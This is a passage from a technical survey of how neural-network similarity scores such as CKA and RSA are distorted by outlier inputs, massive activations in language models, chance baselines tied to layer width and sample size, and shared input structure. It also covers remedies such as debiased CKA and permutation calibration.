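The first factor is the ratio of unmoved to moved inputs. It is 1 when half the inputs stay in place and close to 0 when nearly all move. The second factor is the squared distance from the centre of X to the centre of S, divided by the average squared distance from the centre of X to an input. The product of these two factors is the share of X's variance that lies between the centres of the two groups. The third factor contains the participation ratio, PR = (λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²), where the λs are the variances of X's principal components. This ratio estimates how many directions the variance is spread over, and it ranges from 1 when a single direction has all the variance to p when all p directions have equal amounts.

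The limit takes this form because, when c is very large, a single principal component accounts for almost all of the copy's variance. Positions along that component take only two values, one for the moved inputs and one for the rest, so CKA depends on how strongly X already separated those two groups. If the choice of inputs to move was largely unrelated to the layout of X, the score is near 0. The direction of the move does not affect the limit.

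Davari and colleagues expect the second factor to be small in practice because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. This reasoning seems weak because shrinking all the activations equally leaves the ratio unchanged. The limit is small when the two groups have nearly the same centre or when one group is tiny.

The theorem also covers a single outlier, because after centering, moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. In this case ρ = 1/n and the first factor becomes 1/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier that started at an ordinary distance from the centre, the score approaches 5 / 9,999, or about 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep exactly the same arrangement. The outlier has to be very far away, because moving one of n inputs by c adds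 only about c²/n to the variance. With 100 times as many inputs, it has to move ten times as far to have the same effect.

The displacement may also make no difference to what the network does. A linear classifier multiplies the activations by weights w, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the activations move at right angles to w, the total doesn't change, so the classifier makes the same decisions by the same margins. The CKA score still falls to the limit in the theorem. The next layer's output would also stay the same if all its weight vectors were at right angles to the move.

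This theorem shows how to lower the similarity score between two initially identical representations, but not how unrelated networks could look alike.

### Cubes and photographs

In their first test, Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 units away. They moved the second cube as a block in a random direction and compared the points before and after. Linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes remained separate. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 here, because the first factor is 1 when half of the points do not move, the gap between the cubes accounts for only 0.36% of the original variance, and √PR is about 31.

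They repeated the test with a nonlinear version of CKA that replaces each inner product with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²). The kernel is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant pairs, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The score fell in much the same way, except at the narrowest bandwidth they tried, 0.2 times the median distance between points, where it didn't change.

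The second test used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the representations of 10,000 training images from its last layer before the output and fitted a linear classifier that sorted them into the ten categories with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of all the images in one category in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations soon fell to about 0, while the same linear classifier's accuracy stayed above 90%. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered the score, but only at a much greater distance, as the c²/n rule predicts.

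Davari and colleagues added these displacements by hand, and they acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. If one network sets a category far apart on its own and another doesn't, the drop in CKA reflects a real difference between them, though it greatly exaggerates how much of the representation is affected.

### One outlier that both networks share

The same sensitivity can make unrelated networks look similar. Suppose that networks A and B each represent 1,000 inputs in 10 directions. Values along each direction are normally distributed with variance 1, and A's values are unrelated to B's. Each of the 100 pairs of directions, one from A and one from B, has a squared covariance of about 1/1,000 by chance, so the numerator of CKA is about 0.1. The denominator is √10 × √10 = 10, so the score is about 0.01.

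We now move the same single input by 100 units in both networks, about 32 times its typical distance from the centre, which was √10 ≈ 3.2. The direction of the move in A need not correspond to the direction in B.

- In each network, the variance along the direction of the move rises from 1 to 1 + 100² / 1,000 = 11. The other nine variances stay at 1.
- The covariance between the direction of the move in A and that in B rises from about 0 to 100² / 1,000 = 10.
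- The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared covariances, which is now about 10² = 100.
- The denominator is 11² + 9 × 1² = 130, since both networks have the same variances.

CKA is therefore 100 / 130 ≈ 0.77, although the other 999 inputs are as unrelated as before. A move of 50 units would give a CKA of about 0.30, and a move of 200 units would give about 0.95.

| Score | Unrelated networks | After moving one input by 100 units in both |
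|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, Pearson) | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| RSA (Euclidean, rank correlation) | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 10) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

RSA with Pearson correlation is affected most. The moved input is involved in 999 of the 499,500 pairwise distances. Those distances are all about 100 in both networks, while the rest are around 4, so the correlation mostly reflects that the same entries are large in both distance tables. CCA is nearly unaffected because it weights all directions equally.

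A few extreme inputs can inflate the similarity score between two real networks only if both networks produce extreme representations for the same inputs. Large image classifiers and language models differ in this respect.

### The block structure of large image classifiers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths on small photographs. For each network, they computed linear CKA between every pair of layers and plotted the results as a heatmap. Small networks' heatmaps showed a fine checkerboard. Wider or deeper networks' heatmaps showed a large bright square, which they called the block structure. It meant that many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. The block structure depended on the size of the network relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed it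 when trained on fewer images.

Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When the researchers removed that component before computing CKA, the block almost disappeared. When they compared networks trained from different seeds, layers inside the blocks were highly dissimilar, while layers outside them showed some similarity.

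Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this component to a few images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and plain blue images produced even larger activations. The same was true of white backgrounds and plain white images in another network of the same design trained with a different seed. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images before computing CKA eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined of a 164-layer network, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

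Within a network, then, the same images dominate from layer to layer and raise the score, as the shared outlier did in the example. But the layers' resemblance is partly real. In the earlier experiments, linear probes improved little from layer to layer inside the block, and deleting parts of the block from the network's middle stage barely affected accuracy. Those layers seem to have contributed little to the classification, even though CKA without the dominant images shows that their representations of other images differed.

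Between networks, dominant images lower CKA instead of raising it, because each network has its own and CKA mainly compares two unrelated groups of outliers. Nguyen and colleagues found that several training methods that weakened the block also raised the measured similarity between networks with different seeds. One of them penalised any first component with more than 20% of a layer's variance, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. This fits the idea that the outliers had been hiding convergence, but the new training methods may instead have made the networks more alike. Comparing the original networks without their dominant images would be a cleaner test.

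### Extreme activations in language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and every layer produces a vector of activations for each token. In many models, a few of these vectors are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are single huge values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are neurons with large values at many tokens. In two Llama 2 models, no neuron with massive activations was also an outlier feature.

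Massive activations usually occur at the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this token's norm (the length of its vector) jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models, typically within the first few layers. They proved that the total squared size of a text's token vectors along their strongest direction is at least the squared norm of the first token. So when the first token is far larger than the rest, almost all of the text's squared size lies along one direction. They confirmed this cause in Llama 3 8B by blocking the step that enlarges the first token, after which the entropy of the activations' spread over directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

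Unlike the dominant photographs, these outliers occur at a predictable position. If two models each have a spike at the first token, a token-by-token comparison will have the same extreme rows for both. The spikes within a model also point in nearly the same direction. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found an average angle of only 3.1 degrees between any two high-norm tokens in Llama 2 7B, whatever the text. Suppose that 1% of the rows are first tokens with 1,000 times the usual norm. The difference between first tokens and other tokens then accounts for about 9,900 times as much variance as everything else combined, so CKA between two such models would exceed 0.999 even if they had nothing else in common.

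*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), which gradually replaces one network's parts with another's, used CKA as a training target. It found that untrained blocks of GPT-2 Small already scored 0.98 against trained blocks of GPT-2 Large, which left almost no room for improvement. A few entries in the Gram matrices, the inner products of inputs with themselves, were far larger than the rest. These outliers may not fully explain the high score, because the batches held only 256 examples, and CKA rises by chance when there are fewer examples than neurons.

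Many studies instead average the token vectors of each text, so each text is one row. If the texts are equally long, a constant spike adds the same vector to every row, and centering removes it. Scores computed without centering still include it. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found cosine similarities of about 1.000 between almost any two words, including random pairs, until he left out the first token.

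Averaging can also lower similarity scores. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) used CKA to compare the layers of 16 language models on 10,000 passages. It summarised each model's scores in one number, which falls as the layers become more alike, and compared that number with its value for layers that each add something unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token's norm peaked at 310 times the normal level, the number was 24% below this reference value with the first token included and 41% below without it. Gemma 3 12B, the only model above the reference, moved to between 27% and 42% below it, depending on the correction. The spikes in norm had made these layers look less alike, probably because the spikes were much stronger in some layers than in others.

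A comparison of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, which have different designs, may show the same effect between models. Cárdenas Piepereit compared their middle layers before and after training, using a small set of concept pairs and leaving out Qwen2's first token. CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained models and only 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained ones, while mutual kNN rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. He attributes the low CKA to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. But the low CKA may be partly correct, because a small network he trained to translate Qwen2's activations into FLAN-T5's picked the right match out of 20 only 5% of the time, the same as chance.

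Not every language model has activations this extreme. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found large spikes in Llama 3 8B, so the two studies may have measured different tokens. In random samples of tokens, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the neuron with the highest variance accounted for 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five for 19%. CKA squares variances, which magnifies this moderate concentration. If one direction has 9% of the variance and the other 91% is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the first accounts for about 90% of the sum of squares in CKA's denominator.

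New designs are unlikely to remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models that developed the outliers again inside a separate, protected channel for their answer. If the outliers were a by-product of overloading a single channel, the separate one should have made them unnecessary.

### Remedies and their costs

**Removing outliers** works when it is clear which ones to remove. In the shared-outlier example, dropping one row returns CKA to 0.01. In the image classifiers, the number of images to drop differed between training runs, and two networks may need different images removed. For language models, the first token is an obvious candidate, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma models predict text less well if the beginning-of-text marker is missing from the input. Running the model normally and discarding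 the marker's row afterwards avoids this.

Some researchers remove neurons instead. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered text, drops the five neurons with the highest variance before computing CKA, citing Davari and colleagues as the reason. Their theorem concerns outlying inputs, though, and outlying neurons can be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer help many models predict frequent words, so deleting them discards something the models share. Deleting neurons also makes the score depend on which neurons encode a feature, although CKA was designed to avoid this. A less drastic option is to clip extreme values. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) caps activations at the 95th percentile before computing mutual kNN between vision and language models, though the choice of cutoff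 can still affect the result.

Another correction, unbiased CKA, keeps every row but ignores the inner product of each input with itself. It brings the score in the shared-outlier example close to 0, because nearly all of the false similarity came from one such inner product. It fails when outliers come in groups. If two inputs move together by 100 units in both networks, their inner product with each other is as large as the ones being ignored, and unbiased CKA is still about 0.80. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased version throughout and still saw the block structure, as one would expect if their dominant images pointed in similar directions.

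**Normalising rows**, which scales every input's vector to length 1, stops any single input from dominating, but the score then no longer reflects differences in norm, even meaningful ones. It also leaves directions unchanged, so a large group of outliers that point the same way can still raise the score. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first tokens in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for other tokens. If 10% of the rows share one direction in each network, and the other 90% are unrelated across the networks and spread evenly over 100 directions, CKA after normalising is still 0.50.

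**Rank-based scores** limit the influence of each input by design. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) propose a score that is the share of input triplets on which two networks agree whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. Unrelated networks get about 0.5, whatever their width. They prove that altering a subset of inputs can change the score by no more than the share of triplets that contain an altered input. This limit is 0.003 for one input in 1,000 and about 0.06 for 2% of inputs.

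However, ranks don't record how much closer one input is than another. Soares and colleagues respond that the number of triplets grows quickly as inputs are added, so under suitable conditions the ranks alone eventually determine the whole arrangement up to rotation and scale. Mutual kNN keeps far less information than the ranks do. Ranks also don't protect against an outlying neuron that varies across all the inputs, because that neuron affects every distance.

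A narrow Gaussian kernel reduces the influence of distant points because it treats all faraway pairs as equally dissimilar. As the bandwidth grows, the score approaches linear CKA. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) relates the bandwidth at which this happens to the largest distance in the data divided by the median distance, a ratio that outliers increase. Nguyen and colleagues observed the consequence in large networks, where different kernels gave clearly different maps until the researchers removed the dominant images. For a small network, the maps were similar.

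The narrow kernel may have passed the two-cube test because it assigned almost no similarity to any pair of different points. At a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, two points at the median distance get a kernel value of exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the points in the original cubes are about that far apart, so each point counts as similar only to itself. Ordinary CKA at that bandwidth would be close to 1 for any two such sets of points, even unrelated ones. Kornblith and colleagues, and later Davari and colleagues, found this bandwidth much less informative than wider ones on real networks.

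## Scores that rise by chance with width, depth and small samples

Strong directions and extreme inputs raise a score because the two networks share something, however little, but even two representations that share nothing usually score above 0. Their average score, called the null baseline, depends on the width of the layers, the number of inputs and the number of layers that the researchers compared. A CKA of 0.5 that is strong evidence of shared structure in one study can therefore be due to chance in another.

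### Why unrelated representations do not score zero

Suppose two representations, each with n inputs and d neurons, contain independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of an input's representation with itself, a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Every other entry is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √d. With 10,000 neurons, the diagonal entries are about 10,000 and the others about 100. Both Gram matrices therefore have nearly the same large diagonal, and linear CKA, the cosine similarity between them, is high even though the other entries are unrelated.

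The inner product of the two matrices comes almost entirely from the diagonals and is about n × d². The squared size of each matrix is about n × d² from the diagonal plus n² × d from everything else. Dividing gives

CKA by chance ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the chance score is 0.50, and it rises to 0.89 with eight times as many neurons as inputs. Gröger and colleagues start from the form of CKA that adds up squared covariances between neurons. They prove that when every neuron has variance 1, these add up to d² / (n − 1) on average for two unrelated layers of width d. The sum can be large even though each squared covariance is tiny, because two layers of 1,024 neurons have more than a million of them.

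The chance level of mutual kNN, by contrast, does not depend on width. If two networks A and B are unrelated, B's k nearest neighbours for an input are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, so each of A's neighbours is among them with probability k / (n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16 between vision and language models, about 16 times this chance level.

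The table gives the chance level of each score for unrelated Gaussian representations of 1,024 inputs.

| Score | 128 neurons | 1,024 neurons | 8,192 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 10) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RSA (Euclidean) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CCA reaches 1.00 because it saturates once there are as many neurons as inputs. RSA stays at 0 because all inputs are about equally far apart in any wide random representation, and the correlation used in RSA removes that shared average distance.

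Real layers don't spread their variance evenly over all their neurons, and for them the participation ratio (PR), the estimate of how many directions the variance occupies, matters more than the width. Averaged over every possible shuffling of one network's inputs, linear CKA is exactly

√(PR of A × PR of B) / (n − 1)

with both ratios measured on the same n inputs. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 25 have a null baseline of only 0.02 for 1,024 inputs, whereas the formula for evenly spread variance gives 0.80. Width therefore inflates CKA only if wider layers spread their variance over more directions. Trained networks seem to do this to some extent. Within two families of image models, DINOv2 and AugReg, Gröger and colleagues estimated the score that chance alone would rarely exceed on 1,024 images. It rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation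 of 0.88.

Chance also inflates the score of networks that do share structure. Let b be the null baseline, and let the true CKA be the value that an unlimited number of inputs would give. For evenly spread variance, the measured score is about

b + (1 − b) × true CKA

Suppose three generations of networks have 128, 1,024 and 8,192 neurons per layer, and the true CKA between networks of the same generation is always 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, the measured CKA would be 0.33, then 0.63, then 0.92. The networks would seem to be steadily converging, although their true similarity had stayed the same. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs is fixed and the width grows without limit, measured CKA tends to 1 for any true value between 0 and 1.

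### Brain recordings with the images shuffled

Brain recordings are especially prone to this problem because they combine few inputs with many measurements. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, began with random numbers. They kept one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and widened an unrelated one from 10 columns to 250,000. For unequal widths the chance level of CKA is about

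1 / √((1 + n / width of A) × (1 + n / width of B))

which rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It can't go higher while the first matrix keeps its width, but it approaches 1 if both matrices widen.

They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Some recordings used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and covered 720 images. Others used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head, and covered 1,854 images. As controls, they repeated each comparison with random numbers in place of the recordings, and with the recordings shuffled so that the brain's response to one image was paired with the network's response to another.

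Ordinary CKA was high for random numbers. Real MEG recordings scored no higher than shuffled ones, and real functional MRI recordings scored only slightly higher than shuffled ones. Most of the score therefore did not depend on which image the person was looking at.

Differences in size can also make one brain region look more network-like than another. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. Random data of those sizes would score about 0.76 and 0.37 when compared with a very wide network layer.

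Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general pattern of neural activity, which would explain why shuffled recordings still score well above 0. A simpler explanation is that shuffling the inputs doesn't change the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variance occupies, so shuffled data from any source, neural or not, will have a CKA above 0.

They recommend debiased CKA, another name for unbiased CKA, which removes the large diagonal that caused the problem. Kornblith and colleagues had already published it in 2019, but some later studies still used the ordinary version. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices before centering, with their diagonals set to zero. Write ΣK for the sum of all the entries of K, and Kᵢ for the sum of row i. Then

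H(K, L) = [⟨K, L⟩ + ΣK × ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × Σᵢ KᵢLᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The first term of H compares the matrices entry by entry, and the other two account for centering. The score can fall slightly below 0. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, it was about 0 for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for some regions in the functional MRI recordings, and about 0 for all the MEG recordings. They think less noisy MEG data might still reveal some similarity.

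### When the neurons are a sample too

Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited number of inputs. In neuroscience the neurons are a sample as well, since electrodes reach only a small fraction of the cells in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this makes the debiased score too low. On average it is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

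1 / √((1 + (γ_A − 1) / d_A) × (1 + (γ_B − 1) / d_B))

where d_A and d_B are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ_A and γ_B are the participation ratios of the full populations. The cause is in the denominator of CKA, which compares each population with itself. Some of the products there pair a neuron with itself, and these are systematically large. The numerator, which pairs neurons from different populations, has no such terms.

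In a synthetic test, Chun and colleagues passed the same 300-dimensional random inputs through two independent sets of random weights. With enough neurons, both sets preserve the similarities between the inputs, so the true CKA is 1. With only 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula predicts a debiased score of 0.40. Their estimator, which leaves out the products of a neuron with itself, recovered a value close to 1.

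They also tested the new estimator on electrode recordings from two monkeys. When they split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two groups, the groups should have matched perfectly on average, with a score of 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well short of that, by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few. Debiased CKA's misleadingly low scores also made it look as if the primary visual cortex separated categories of objects, because its responses to one category seemed to have a different structure from its responses to another. With the new estimator, the two structures were nearly identical.

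Chun and colleagues argue that Murphy and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion from random matrices. Debiased CKA gives 0 for random matrices at any width because it corrects for the sampling of inputs. That result doesn't show that the score is insensitive to the number of neurons when the true CKA is above 0.

The same CKA score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the inputs or the neurons are the sample. For two matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, each with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, ordinary CKA is 0.50. If the inputs are a sample and the layers are complete, the true value is 0, so 0.50 is an overestimate. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the inputs are fixed and the neurons are sampled from two infinite populations. As the number of neurons grows, all pairs of inputs become equally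 dissimilar in both populations, so the two Gram matrices become identical. The true value is then 1, and 0.50 is an underestimate.

For artificial networks the first reading usually makes more sense, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer and so have no unseen neurons to correct for. When Gröger and colleagues applied Chun and colleagues' estimator to synthetic layers with a shared signal, its scores stayed near the maximum at every width, far above those of debiased CKA. For unrelated layers, its scores averaged about 0 but varied widely.

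### How many inputs and neurons are enough

No formula can remove the bias of CKA completely when both inputs and neurons are samples. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Every neuron in population A responds to the inputs with the same pattern. Each neuron in population B has that pattern with probability p, and otherwise has a second, uncorrelated one. The true CKA is

p / √(2p² − 2p + 1)

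The only information about p in a sample of B's neurons is the number that have the first pattern. The average value of any estimator based on that count is a polynomial in p. The expression above is not a polynomial, so the two can't be equal over any range of p, and every estimator is wrong on average for some populations. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of squared Procrustes distance.

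Xiong and colleagues therefore study centered kernel distance (CKD), which measures the distance between two centered Gram matrices instead of the angle between them. Its square does have an unbiased estimator, because it involves no division by estimated quantities. They prove that the variance of this estimator is at most a constant times

CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/d_A + 1/d_B

The input dimension doesn't appear in this rate, so comparing representations of natural photographs need not take more data than comparing representations of simple patterns.

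If a study has 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Doubling the inputs lowers it only to 0.0205, while doubling the neurons lowers it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to use roughly as many inputs as neurons. In trained image classifiers and recordings from monkeys, the variance fell as the bound predicts.

This advice is wrong for ordinary CKA, which has a chance level of 0.50 when there are as many inputs as neurons and the variance is evenly spread. With evenly spread variance, a study needs at least 19 times as many inputs as neurons to bring the chance level below 0.05. More generally, it needs about 20 times as many inputs as the participation ratio measured on those inputs. CKD has a different drawback: unlike CKA, it changes when one network's activations all double in size.

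### Reporting the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network should resemble which layer of another. Many compare every pair and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores, and it will be above average even if all of them are due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues prove that, for M pairs of layers, the expected maximum is at most

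null baseline + C × σ × √(log M)

where σ measures how much the chance scores fluctuate and C is a constant of at most 3. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 is about 1 standard deviation above the average, the highest of 144 is 2.6 above it, and the highest of 16,384 is 4 above it. The bound doesn't require independence, but neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is usually smaller.

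Picking the highest score from many pairs of layers raises it only slightly when there are many inputs. For unrelated Gaussian layers with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the standard deviation of linear CKA is below 0.001, so the highest score among 16,384 pairs is less than 0.01 above the chance level of 0.50. The increase is larger with few inputs, because the scores fluctuate more. It can also be larger if the chance level differs between layers. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with participation ratios of 10 have a chance level of 0.01, while two with ratios of 200 have a chance level of 0.20. Picking the highest score then favours layers whose variance is spread over the most dimensions, whether or not they are the most alike, and a deeper network is more likely to include such a layer.

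### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring the scores that chance produces in the networks under study. They keep both sets of activations but shuffle which of B's rows is paired with which of A's, which breaks the link between the two sets.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, and record the maximum, T.
2. Draw one random order of the n inputs, and rearrange the rows of every layer of network B in that order.
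3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again, and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new random order each time.
5. Put T and all the shuffled maxima in one list, sort it, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report the calibrated score, (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.
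7. Report the p-value, which is the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as T, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

If the best raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1. In the example of the three generations of networks, the same rescaling would bring 0.33, 0.63 and 0.92 back to about 0.25 each.

All of B's layers must get the same shuffle because layers of one network resemble each other. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy that resemblance and exaggerate how high the best score gets by chance. Recomputing the maximum in step 3 corrects for depth. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest result removes only part of the inflation.

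The method works with any score that has a known maximum, including mutual kNN, which has no debiased version. When applied to CKA for a single pair of layers, it gives nearly the same values as debiased CKA. It takes little compute for scores based on Gram matrices or neighbour lists, because the computer builds these once and then only reorders them for each shuffle. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual kNN.

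### Tests on synthetic data

To test for false alarms, Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons. They drew the values from normal distributions and from distributions with more extreme values. Most raw scores rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at 0. After calibration, false alarms occurred in at most about 5% of cases, the rate the threshold allows. This limit is mathematically guaranteed for independent inputs, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct.

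A method that never detected anything would also raise no false alarms, so its power, the share of real similarities it detects, is more informative. When the researchers added a common signal to both representations, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. A signal spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than a signal in one direction. When the noise was strong enough to hide the signal, calibrated scores fell to about 0, while raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6.

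The depth test used pairs of unrelated synthetic networks with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many neurons as inputs. The highest raw CKA between any layer of one network and any layer of the other rose with the number of layers, but the highest calibrated CKA did not. Every layer in this test was independent of the others, which makes searching for the best pair more misleading than it would be in a real network.

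They also varied the number of shuffles. The thresholds stabilized after about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores for unrelated data sometimes jumped above 0 until they used 100 to 200.

### What calibration leaves in the score

The guarantee against false alarms requires exchangeable inputs, meaning that if the networks were unrelated, all pairings of their rows would be equally likely. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 frames from ten videos. Frames from one video resemble each other, so there are only about ten independent items, and two networks can match on ten items by luck. Shuffling all the frames scatters each video, which makes such lucky matches much rarer in the shuffled data than in the original, so the threshold is too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data, for example exchanging whole videos or only frames within the same video.

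A high null baseline also makes the calibrated score imprecise. If the threshold is 0.89, the formula divides by 0.11, so an error of 0.01 in the raw score becomes 0.09 in the calibrated one. Xiong and colleagues object more generally that setting a new zero point doesn't correct the bias that comes from sampling inputs or neurons. This matters most for brain recordings, where calibration can remove chance similarity but can't restore what unrecorded neurons would have added.

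The test's most important limit is that it rejects only the hypothesis that the networks are unrelated. That hypothesis is easy to reject, and Gröger and colleagues rejected it for all 204 pairs of vision and language models they examined, with both global and local scores. Calibration also doesn't remove the inflation caused by strong directions and extreme inputs. In the earlier example, one shared outlier raised CKA to 0.77. A random shuffle pairs the outlier with itself only once in 1,000 tries, so the average shuffled score is about 0.003 and the calibrated score is still about 0.77. The two networks that shared one strong direction out of 100 would also keep nearly all of their 0.99 score.

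Calibration also can't show whether a similarity comes from training. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated, untrained networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at 0. This can't hold for untrained networks in general. Chun and colleagues' synthetic test has the same design, but its true CKA is 1, because enough random neurons preserve the similarities between the inputs. Shuffling removes both the similarity that comes from the inputs and any that the networks have learned, so the calibrated score includes both.

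## Similarity that comes from the inputs and not from learning

Two untrained networks can score as highly similar, even with plenty of data and no outliers, because both receive the same inputs. If two photographs are nearly alike pixel by pixel, most networks produce nearly the same response to both, whatever their weights. Each network's table of similarities between photographs therefore resembles the table for the raw photographs, so the two networks' tables resemble each other. Shuffling-based calibration does not remove this resemblance from the score.

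### How the inputs shape both networks

Each neuron in an untrained layer computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs. The product of a neuron's activations for two inputs, averaged over many such neurons, is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs. The Gram matrix of a wide untrained layer is therefore close to a scaled copy of the Gram matrix of the raw data. Nonlinear layers distort the copy but usually keep similar inputs close together.

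Two networks can get a high similarity score even if neither exactly reproduces the similarities among the raw inputs. Suppose each network's similarity table correlates at 0.9 with the table for the raw inputs, and the remaining variation in one network's table is uncorrelated with that in the other's. The two networks' tables then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Wider layers preserve the similarity structure of their inputs more closely, so this kind of inflation can grow with network size. For the two random layers in Chun and colleagues' synthetic test, the same formula gives a debiased CKA of 0.40 with 200 neurons per layer, 0.87 with 2,000 and 0.99 with 20,000, although neither layer has learned anything.

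Davari and colleagues found high scores of this kind between trained and untrained networks. They trained one nine-layer classifier normally on CIFAR-10, trained a second on the same photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left a third untrained. CKA between the normal network and each of the others was high in the early layers, whether or not the networks started from the same random weights. The small-sample inflation of ordinary CKA can't explain this result, because they used an unbiased version. Yet the filters in the first two layers (the small grids of weights applied to each patch of an image) looked completely different in the three networks, and linear probes trained on those layers to classify the photographs reached different accuracies.

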